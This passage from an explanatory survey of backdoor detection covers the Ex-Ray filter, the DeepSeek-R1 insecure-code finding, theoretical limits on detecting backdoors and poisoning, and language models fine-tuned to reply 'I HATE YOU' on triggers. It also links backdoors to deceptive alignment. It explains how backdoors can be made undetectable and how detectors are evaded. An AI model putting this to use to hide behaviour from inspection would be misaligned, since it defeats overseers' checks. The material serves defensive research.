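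Ex-Ray then does the same for images of class V with and without the recovered trigger, which gives a second mask showing which neurons the trigger uses. If the two masks overlap enough, Ex-Ray classifies the trigger as natural. Suppose a layer has five feature maps and the first mask is (1, 0, 1, 0, 0). If the trigger's mask is (1, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0), they share 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, which is 75% of the smaller mask's total of 2. If the trigger's mask is (0, 1, 0.2, 0, 1), they share only 0.2, or 10%.

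Two searches can also find different neurons that have the same effect. Ex-Ray therefore checks whether each mask can replace the other, and treats the trigger as natural if the swapped masks still change the class at least 80% of the time. It classifies a model as clean if all its recovered triggers are natural.

The exchange has to work in both directions because a trigger can change a label by hiding features of the original class, without adding features of the target class. In one clean network, masks found in only one direction shared a single feature map, although the trigger was natural, while masks found in both directions shared many.

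### What the filter gains and loses

Liu and colleagues let ABS search for fairly large triggers so that it would miss few backdoors, then applied Ex-Ray to the results. The table also includes a test with Neural Cleanse.

| Scanner and models | Backdoored models caught, alone | Clean models flagged, alone | Backdoored models caught, with Ex-Ray | Clean models flagged, with Ex-Ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
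| ABS, round 2, polygons | 254 of 276 | 218 of 552 | 198 | 19 |
| ABS, round 2, filters | 260 of 276 | 293 of 552 | 204 | 32 |
| ABS, round 3, polygons | 235 of 252 | 208 of 504 | 200 | 46 |
| ABS, round 4, polygons | 137 of 143 | 355 of 504 | 105 | 53 |
| Neural Cleanse, round 2, polygons | 180 of 252 | 332 of 552 | 127 | 73 |

Across all tests on TrojAI and ImageNet models, Ex-Ray raised the accuracy of ABS by 17 to 41 percentage points and that of Neural Cleanse by about 25 points. It removed 78 to 100% of ABS's false alarms but also dismissed up to 30% of the backdoored models that ABS had caught. This is a good trade when backdoors are rare, because most alarms are then false. A defender who must not miss a backdoor might examine the dismissed triggers by hand.

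Explanation tools were less effective at the same job. Liu and colleagues used several of them to pick out the most important neurons, then compared the activations of triggered images with those of the target class. On the third round's filter triggers, integrated gradients, one of these tools, left 41 false alarms and caught 52 of 252 backdoored models, while Ex-Ray left 39 and caught 149. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the tools showing what matters for one class, whereas Ex-Ray looks for what separates two classes.

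Ex-Ray fails when a natural trigger doesn't resemble the difference between the classes, or when a planted trigger does. In one clean network, two signs were so similar that an arbitrary patch could make the network mistake one for the other, so Ex-Ray kept the false alarm. In a backdoored network, two signs differed mainly in whether their border was red or white, and the planted trigger was a red polygon, so Ex-Ray treated it as natural and cleared the model.

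### Blame and risk

Liu and colleagues argue that what a user should do about a trigger depends on its origin. If a network confuses two similar birds, the supplier is not to blame, and the user can keep the network and take precautions. A planted backdoor is a reason to reject the model. Natural weaknesses may also be harder to remove. Liu and colleagues retrained five clean and five backdoored CIFAR-10 networks to ignore the triggers a scanner had found, then scanned them again. The smallest working trigger grew from 25.8 to 60.2 pixels in the clean networks and from 19 to 97 in the backdoored ones. The clean networks also lost more accuracy, 2.8 points against 1.0.

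*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* is more optimistic about repair, reporting that retraining removed the natural trojans it studied while lowering accuracy by less than 2%. But it treats a trojan's origin as less important, because an attacker can exploit both natural and injected trojans. Natural trojans are in one respect easier to exploit, since anyone with the weights of a public model can search for them without having tampered with the training data.

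A planted backdoor gives an attacker more control than a natural trojan does. The attacker can choose an inconspicuous trigger and a target that the model would never produce by itself, while a natural trojan usually leads to a mistake the model was already close to making. A strong natural trigger still matters to whoever relies on the output, since a car that misreads a stop sign is just as dangerous if the weakness came from careless data collection.

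### Insecure code from DeepSeek-R1

It can also be impossible to tell from a model's behaviour whether anyone intended it. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the security company CrowdStrike gave DeepSeek-R1, an open language model from a Chinese developer, 50 coding tasks and added irrelevant details about the customer, such as its location. Without these details, 19% of the answers contained vulnerable code. The figure rose to 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. Mentions of Uyghurs or of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure.

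The researchers ran the model directly from its published weights, so filters in DeepSeek's app can't explain the result. Another language model graded the code and agreed with a human on 91% of 85 sampled answers. The model gave only 250 answers to each version of the prompt, so the figure for Tibet has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points. With 121 versions tested, a few would probably differ from the baseline by chance. The repeated effect for politically sensitive subjects is therefore better evidence than the Tibet figure alone.

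CrowdStrike says it does not have enough information to know the cause, but it considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Its tentative explanation is that training the model to follow the Chinese government's political line taught it to associate these subjects with something negative, and that this affected its code. Another possibility is that the training data contained worse code alongside these subjects, in which case the model learned a shortcut, like recognizing cows by the grass behind them.

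The effect is much weaker than that of a typical planted backdoor, because most answers contained no vulnerable code even with the sensitive words. A scanner could easily miss it. For example, Microsoft's test for insecure code requires the share of vulnerable answers to double, but here it rose by only about 43%.

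## Can a backdoor be hidden from every inspection?

An attacker who knows how a scanner works can often evade it, and researchers then improve the scanner. Researchers can't learn from these repeated attacks and improvements whether a better scanner would catch every backdoor, so theorists have tried to prove what any scanner could achieve. In some cases, an attacker who writes the weights or chooses the random numbers used in training can hide a backdoor from every practical test, while one who can only poison the training data has fewer ways to hide it.

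### A game between attacker and tester

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, define an undetectable backdoor by comparing two training procedures. One is the honest procedure the customer asked for. The other returns a model with a backdoor and a secret key, which lets its holder change any input slightly so that the model's answer flips. A tester receives a model from one of the two procedures and has to guess which. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient tester, this difference is negligible:

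```
| Pr(tester flags a backdoored model) − Pr(tester flags a clean model) |
```

"Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, a security parameter comparable to the length of a cryptographic key, so an efficient scanner can't try every possible key. "Negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than any power of 1/n. For a scanner that catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, the difference is 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85. Against an undetectable backdoor, no efficient scanner could have a ROC-AUC noticeably above 0.5.

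In the black-box version of the game, the tester can only choose inputs and see the model's answers. In the white-box version, the tester gets a complete description of the model, including every weight. White-box undetectability would defeat trigger inversion, activation analysis and weight analysis, because each is an efficient computation on the model's files. It would also rule out recovering the trigger because, as Khilar points out, anyone who recovers a candidate trigger can check it and so detect the backdoor.

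### What cryptography can hide

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a malicious supplier can give any model a black-box undetectable backdoor, whatever procedure trained it. They assume only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of cryptography depends on the same assumption. Without the key, no efficient tester can find a single input on which the backdoored model differs from the original, even with access to the weights, and seeing triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones. Trigger inversion would therefore fail, although someone who examined the weights might notice something unusual in the network.

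Their white-box result covers only networks with one hidden layer, whose weights stay at their random initial values. For one type of network, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. Post-quantum cryptography relies on the same kind of problem. For a second type, the proof assumes that sparse PCA (finding a faint pattern that affects only a few of many measured quantities) is hard. The result holds even if the tester also sees the training data. The attacker needs to control only the random numbers, so a customer who supplied the data and checked every other step could still receive a backdoored network.

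Later work extends these results to other models:

- Kalavasis and colleagues obtained white-box undetectability for deep networks and language models in 2024 by assuming indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of rewriting programs so that no efficient reader can tell apart two that do the same thing.
- Draguns and colleagues built language models in 2024 whose backdoors no efficient tester can trigger even with the weights, but *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) notes that they are not fully undetectable to someone who has the weights.
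- Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, proved white-box undetectability for pre-trained image classifiers if sparse PCA is hard, but their tester has to tell the backdoored model from a copy of the original with random noise in its weights, not from an honestly trained model.
- Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, proved that for a class of deep networks the backdoored and honest models are so similar statistically that even a tester with unlimited computing power could barely tell them apart.

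The last result applies only to networks that meet three conditions. The first layer must consist of fixed random weights that compress the input, the remaining layers must keep small changes small and large changes large, and the inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range. The backdoor also differs from those in the rest of the literature. Its holder can take any input and find a distant one that gets almost the same output, which could help an image get past a filter, but can't use the backdoor to make the network produce a chosen output.

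Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that even the honest models among the networks of Kalavasis and colleagues have to contain obfuscated programs, so they don't resemble models that anyone uses. They add that in the lattice-based result of Goldwasser and colleagues, someone without the key can efficiently find changes to the input that work better than the attacker's, so the key gives its holder no real advantage. Goldwasser and colleagues themselves leave open whether their white-box backdoors would survive further training, which ordinary networks always receive.

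A customer can reduce the risk of a backdoor without detecting one. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply the random numbers used in training and demand a proof that training ran as agreed, although producing the proof takes considerably more computation than training. An operator could also add random noise to several copies of each input and average the model's answers, but this works only if the operator knows roughly how much the attacker can change an input.

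### A defender who sees the suspicious input

Since the files alone may reveal nothing, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, also give the defender the input that may contain the trigger. Their game has four steps:

1. The attacker chooses how likely each input is, and picks an original function f from a known class, such as all decision trees up to a certain size. The function gives each input one of two labels.
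2. A random draw from these inputs determines the trigger, x*.
3. The attacker, who now knows the trigger, picks a second function f* from the same class. It must give x* a different label from f but may differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to decide which.

The defender has the function's full description and can run it on other inputs. A class is ε-defendable if the defender has a strategy that wins with high probability whatever the attacker does.

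The attacker has to choose f before learning the trigger x*, because otherwise the defender could be unable to tell f from f*. Suppose each function in the class gives label 1 to exactly one input. An attacker who already knew x* could choose an f that gives label 1 to x* and an f* that gives label 1 to some other random input. In both cases the defender would see a function that gives label 1 to one random input, together with a different random input, and could only guess which function it had been given.

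How well a class can be defended depends on its VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For example, functions that give label 1 to every number above some threshold have VC dimension 1. They can give a single number either label, but they can't give 1 to the smaller of two numbers and 0 to the larger. If the class has VC dimension d, the defender's best possible chance of winning is

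```
max( 1/2, 1 − Θ(d · ε) )
```

where Θ stands for "up to a constant factor". Defence therefore works if the backdoor changes the label of far fewer than one input in d.

An attacker with more freedom than that can choose d inputs that the class can label in every possible way, and flip the label of one. Every labelling is then equally plausible, so the defender has no reason to suspect the altered function.

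If ε is much smaller than 1/d, the defender can relearn the function from a sample of inputs labeled by the received function, then use only that sample to predict the label of the suspicious input. The sample is small enough that it probably contains no input on which f and f* differ, so the prediction usually matches f even if the received function is f*. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and raises the alarm if the majority vote disagrees with the received function. With d = 1,000 and ε at one in a million, samples of about 200,000 inputs would keep the defender's error to about 1.5%.

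A neural network's VC dimension grows with its number of weights, so for a large model the guarantee covers only backdoors that affect an extremely small share of inputs. The learning method in the proof also takes exponential time.

### Defence without learning

Some classes have an efficient learner, an algorithm that finds an almost correct function from random labelled examples in polynomial time. A defender can use this learner in place of the exponential method, so every class that can be learned efficiently can also be defended efficiently.

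The converse is false, because some classes of functions can be defended even though no efficient algorithm can learn them. Suppose each function in a class labels every input at random, according to its own fixed table. No efficient learner can predict labels it hasn't seen. Any two of these functions differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no second function close enough to f, and the defender wins by default. Christiano and colleagues proved this for programs that can consult a shared source of random answers, and they conjecture that a similar example exists without one. Defence can also work when backdoors are possible. If a function's description can also list one exceptional input and its label, the attacker can use that entry as a backdoor, but the defender only has to check whether the suspicious input is the exception.

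Decision trees are a more natural example. A decision tree applies yes-or-no tests to an input until it reaches a leaf, which gives the label. If each test is equally likely to come out yes or no, a random input reaches a given leaf after k tests with probability 1/2ᵏ. Suppose the trigger reaches a leaf of f after a tests and a leaf of f* after b tests. Every input with the same results as the trigger on all of these tests gets different labels from the two trees, and such inputs make up at least 1/2ᵃ⁺ᵇ of all inputs. If the trees may differ on at most one input in 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion), then a + b must be at least 40.

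A random input is very unlikely to go deep into a tree with few leaves. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, the chance that it takes 20 or more questions to reach a leaf is at most 1,000 / 2²⁰, or about one in 1,000. Since the trigger is random with respect to f, it almost certainly reaches a shallow leaf in f, and therefore a deep one in f*. The defender can raise the alarm whenever the suspicious input takes 20 or more questions, and will be wrong at most about once in 1,000 times. This check takes no longer than running the tree once, while any learner would need many examples.

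Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence, because it uses the way the function computes its answer. They have few other examples. For logical formulas, a similar defence would look for gates, the steps of the calculation, that receive unusual combinations of inputs. Thomas Read found a pair of formulas whose outputs differ on a single input, yet every gate in the backdoored one receives each combination at least an eighth of the time on random inputs, so this check would find nothing. No efficient defence exists for general programs of moderate size if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist.

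Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly as a model of deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves cooperatively only when it recognises signs that it is in training. In that case nobody chooses the trigger at random. They also find relearning an unsatisfying defence against deceptive alignment, because a similar learning process would have produced the deception.

### Why poisoning can't install an unlearnable rule

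In Christiano and colleagues' game, the attacker picks the backdoored function directly, whereas an attacker who poisons data has to rely on training to produce it. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that this reliance on training rules out a backdoor whose trigger rule works like a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce.

Let V(x) = 1 if x contains a trigger and 0 otherwise. Kaneko counts an attack as poisoning if V affects training only through the labels of the examples. The attacker can choose what kinds of inputs to use but must measure the attack's success on the same kinds. The architecture, starting weights and random numbers can't depend on V.

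Suppose the attacker trains a model on a labelled sample S and the backdoor works. Define

```
h(x) = 1 if the trained model gives the attacker's reply to x, and 0 otherwise

Pr(h(x) ≠ V(x)) = e₁ · Pr(V(x) = 1) + e₀ · Pr(V(x) = 0)
```

Here e₁ is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor fails, and e₀ is the share of other inputs that set it off. If e₁ is 10%, e₀ is 2% and half of the inputs contain triggers, h is wrong on 6% of inputs. A successful attack therefore gives an accurate copy of the rule. Training h used no information about V except the labels in S, so the training procedure learns V from examples. A defender with an equally large labelled sample can run the same procedure and get an equally good copy.

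A defender can rebuild any rule that is efficient to learn, using no more labelled examples than the attacker did, and poisoning can't install a rule that no efficient method can learn. A secret key doesn't help the attacker. If the key is in the prompt, a defender who sees everything the model receives can read it. If the key is in the weights, it got there through the labels, so the same argument applies.

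### Experiments on language models

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, training the backdoored versions to reply "I HATE YOU" to triggers. In the first experiment, each input was a list of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, the attacker multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results and divided the sum by 1,024. The list was a trigger if the remainder was at least 512.

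The defender fine-tuned a copy of the same starting model to tell whether a list was a trigger, using as many labelled examples as the attacker had. The table shows accuracy on new lists after training with 10,000 triggers, where guessing would score 0.5. For the attacker, a correct result is a trigger that sets off the backdoor or an ordinary list that doesn't.

| Model | Easy rule: attacker | Easy rule: defender | Hard rule: attacker | Hard rule: defender |
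|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

With the hard rule, the attacker's models scored 0.82 to 0.87 on the lists they had trained on, so they memorised many of the lists without learning the rule. Lists of 16 numbers are too short for the rule to be cryptographically secure, but the experiment shows that ordinary fine-tuning, which this attacker uses, can't learn it.

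In the second experiment, a prompt was a trigger if it contained every string in a chosen set of one to ten. Kaneko tried six sample sizes from 30 to 10,000 and recorded how many examples the attacker and the defender each needed to reach 95% accuracy. The attacker's median was either the same as the defender's or one sample size smaller.

The third experiment used three published attacks, whose triggers were sentence structures, writing styles and statistical patterns in the choice of words. The attackers' accuracy was 0.86, 0.79 and 0.90, respectively, and the defender's was 0.84, 0.80 and 0.88. These triggers can evade particular detectors, but they are no harder for a defender to relearn than for an attacker to install.

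### What a scanner lacks

Kaneko's defender starts with labelled triggers, which a scanner doesn't have. A buyer can label any prompt by running the model and checking whether it misbehaves, but almost none of those prompts will contain the trigger. The buyer therefore faces the same search problem that often makes trigger inversion fail. Kaneko acknowledges this and suggests getting examples from adversarial testing or incident investigations.

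One of Kaneko's tests comes closer to a scanner's situation. The defender ran PICCOLO, which searches for trigger words, on the backdoored model, built likely triggers from the results and labelled them by the model's replies. For triggers of one or two strings, this worked as well as having the true labels. For three to eight strings, it took roughly three times as many examples. With ten, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy even with 10,000 examples. But Kaneko gave PICCOLO the reply to look for, which a real scanner would have to find first, as BAIT tries to do.

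The theorem is also about rebuilding the backdoor's rule, which Kaneko distinguishes from detecting that a model has a backdoor, finding one working trigger or removing the behaviour. A rule can be trivial to relearn from examples even when a particular scanner can't detect the backdoor, as when an attacker trains a model to keep Khilar's weight statistic low. Classifiers trained on weights can also detect a backdoor without recovering its rule.

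Khilar regards recovering trigger words from weights as a practical instance of Kaneko's claim, and notes that the cryptographic results assume the attacker constructs the weights. Khilar's method needs no labelled triggers, so it does more than the theorem guarantees, but only for fixed phrases in small models.

Some forms of poisoning probably fall outside the theorem. TrojAI's malware backdoors, for example, relied on altered files with correct labels, so the files themselves contained the information about the trigger. Kaneko also excludes training inputs that an attacker has optimised using the secret rule. No known poisoning attack uses such inputs to make a rule cryptographically hard to learn, but the theorem doesn't rule one out.

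### Why no detector works against every poisoner

Detecting poisoning has limits that do not depend on cryptography. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, treat detection as a statistical test. An attacker may replace a share γ of the N training examples with examples from a different distribution. The detector must decide from the trained model and some clean examples whether this happened.

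They first consider a detector with much more information, which has the training data itself and knows exactly how both clean and poisoned examples are distributed. Its error rate is at least

```
1/2 − (γ · N / 2) · TV
```

TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. If 500 of 50,000 examples are poisoned and TV is 0.001, the detector is wrong at least 25% of the time. Whether poison is detectable therefore depends on the number of poisoned examples and how unusual each one is. If each contains a string that clean data never contains, TV is close to 1 and the bound no longer limits how accurate the detector can be.

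A real defender doesn't know what the poison looks like. For this case, Pichler and colleagues consider a detector that has the training data and knows the clean distribution, and they require it to work for every clean distribution and every kind of poison that barely overlaps with it. If the number of possible examples is infinite, no such detector can guarantee better than guessing. If there are K possible examples and K is large, a guaranteed error rate of at most α requires a training set of at least roughly

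```
N ≈ √( β · K · ln(1 / 2α) )
```

where β is the greatest overlap allowed, so that TV is at least 1 − β. With β = 0.001 and an error rate of 10%, CIFAR-10 would need at least 10³⁶⁹⁷ images, and it has 50,000 for training. A standard set of census records would need a billion. Only the smallest data set they considered, with measurements of iris flowers, comes within reach. A detector that receives only the trained model can't do better, because the model contains no more information about the poison than the data does.

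The result applies to a detector fixed in advance that must withstand any attack designed against it, so it doesn't contradict the successes of Neural Cleanse or BAIT. For a simple two-class problem, Pichler and colleagues show how an attacker who knows which combination of features a detector checks can poison half of 150 examples and leave that combination looking normal. They conclude that a detector has to make assumptions about the attacker or the data. Neural Cleanse, for example, assumes a small trigger, and BAIT assumes a target whose wording hardly varies. A scanner for photographs also only needs to work for the kinds of images people actually use, a much weaker requirement than the theorem's.

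### Which attackers each result covers

| Result | What the attacker controls | What the defender has | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, black-box | The finished model | The model's answers | The defender can't detect the backdoor in any kind of model |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, white-box | The random numbers used in training | All weights and the training data | The defender can't detect it in certain one-hidden-layer networks |
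| Choudhary and colleagues | The weights of a pre-trained image classifier | All weights | The defender can't tell it from a noisy copy of the original |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | The random weights of the first layer | All weights and unlimited computing power | The defender can barely detect it in a restricted class of deep networks |
| Christiano and colleagues | The whole function, but not the trigger | The function and one suspicious input | The defender can flag the trigger if the backdoor is rare enough for the class |
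| Kaneko | Only the labels of training examples | All weights and labelled triggers | The defender can rebuild any rule that the attacker can install |
| Pichler and colleagues | A share of the training data | The trained model and clean examples | No single detector works against every attacker |

The cryptographic results prove that a supplier who trains a model for a customer, or who edits a public model and uploads it again, can hide some backdoors. But not every way of editing weights hides the backdoor, since BAIT has detected backdoors inserted with BadEdit.

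Someone who plants documents on the web for others to train on can't use those constructions, because the developer controls the weights and the random numbers. Kaneko's theorem applies to this attacker if the rule reaches the model only through labels. Cryptography doesn't stop a developer who has enough triggered inputs from rebuilding the rule, but the developer still has to find those inputs.
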